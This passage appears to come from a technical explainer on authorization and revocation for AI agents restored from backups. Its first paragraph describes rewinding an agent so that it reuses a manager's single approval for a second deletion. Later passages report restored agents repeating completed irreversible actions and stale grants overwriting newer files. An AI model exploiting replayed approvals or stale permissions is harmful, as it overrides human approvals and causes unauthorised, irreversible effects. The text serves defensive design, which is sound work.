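The backup may also contain approvals that the replica has already used. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an employee gets a manager's approval for one deletion, and the agent carries it out. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete something else. The agent's restored memory shows the approval as unused, although the manager agreed to only one deletion.

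A restart made without malicious intent can cause similar harm. A language model rarely writes exactly the same request twice, so a restored agent may ask for the same refund under a new reference number, and the payment service then can't recognise the duplicate. ACRFence tested restoration with the Claude Code agent software running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated a completed action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

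ACRFence therefore requires that a restored agent not repeat an irreversible effect and that a used approval stay used. The replica can't enforce either rule from its own backup, because the backup predates the effect and the use of the approval. The payment service or the gateway has to keep a record of those events. A LogAct agent could also expose the duplicate by numbering its payment requests from the log.

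Restoring a genuine, complete backup can still be dangerous if the backup is outdated. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) separates the older question of whether a system returns to a consistent state from the question of whether somebody has restored a genuine but outdated state. The second question has received little attention for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works and warns that recovery can grant a revoked permission again.

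One remedy is to treat the restored replica as a new one. Under the rules in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a restored copy gets a new identity even if every byte matches the original, and it can't reissue authority the original has lost. In the shop, the replica would start without permissions, read the log to its latest entry and receive only the rights still in force. It would also have to check the payment service for unfinished refunds before starting any refund.

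An old permission grant can cause harm even if nobody has revoked it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* tested this on a system in which people approve an agent's file changes. While one session waited for approval to write a file, another session wrote a newer version. The system then released the first session's write, checked its permission and overwrote the newer file. Only one live run tested such a grant, so the result shows that the fault can occur but not how often.

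In 300 controlled cases, the researchers compared that system with one that also checked the file's version. The version check blocked all 160 outdated writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. The researchers also note that a time limit can't replace the version check. A short limit rejects changes that took a person a long time to review, while a long one allows changes that a quick edit has already made outdated. A lease on the refund right has the same weakness, because it limits how long the permission lasts but doesn't prevent order 88 from changing in the meantime.

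Restoring one record may leave other copies untouched. In the same paper, Google's Agent Development Kit correctly hid the removed part of a conversation after a rewind, but its memory exporter read the original record and exported removed material in six of nine histories. When the researchers cleared all the stored state of a chat program, they removed the deleted material but also the history the program needed for its tasks. Neither experiment restored a whole replica from a backup, but they suggest that the shop should check every store a replica reads from, including its memory and its queues.

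Restoring the ordering service from a backup that ended at entry 59 would be worse, because the service would lose both revocations of C's delegations and could give the number 60 to a new grant. Zhu and Wang assume that recovery never lowers an epoch. VERA partly protects against this, because a gateway that has received a log with 61 entries rejects any log that is shorter or has a different history. But a gateway restored from the same night's backup would have no record of the longer log and would accept the old one.

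### Services that offer no fence and no query

Some outside services offer no way to check or stop an agent's requests after a revocation. Suppose an agent asks a gift-card company to send a customer a $400 card the next morning, and the connection fails before the company replies. An hour later, the shop revokes the agent's permission. The company offers no way to list scheduled cards, cancel them or refuse requests made under an old epoch.

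The shop's records are the same whether the request arrived or got lost. Zhu and Wang prove that no program limited to such records can always determine whether the revoked permission can still have an effect, for the same reason that delivery records can't prove a revocation complete. The verdict has to remain "indeterminate" until new evidence arrives.

Deleting the agent's key at the company may block new requests once the company's servers apply the change, but it doesn't withdraw a card that the company has already scheduled. A time limit helps only if the company enforces it, for example by discarding any request it hasn't completed within 24 hours. The shop could then wait out that period, plus an allowance for clock error, and treat the request as closed.

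If the company offers no such limit, the shop can at least restrict its possible loss beforehand. It can keep the company's key at its own gateway, which then handles every request and can block new ones and record those it sends. It can also give agents a small budget for that company or require a person to approve each card. If the gateway's record shows three unanswered requests for $400 cards when the revocation takes effect, up to $1,200 in cards may still go out. The shop should treat that sum as spent until the company's statement shows which cards it sent.
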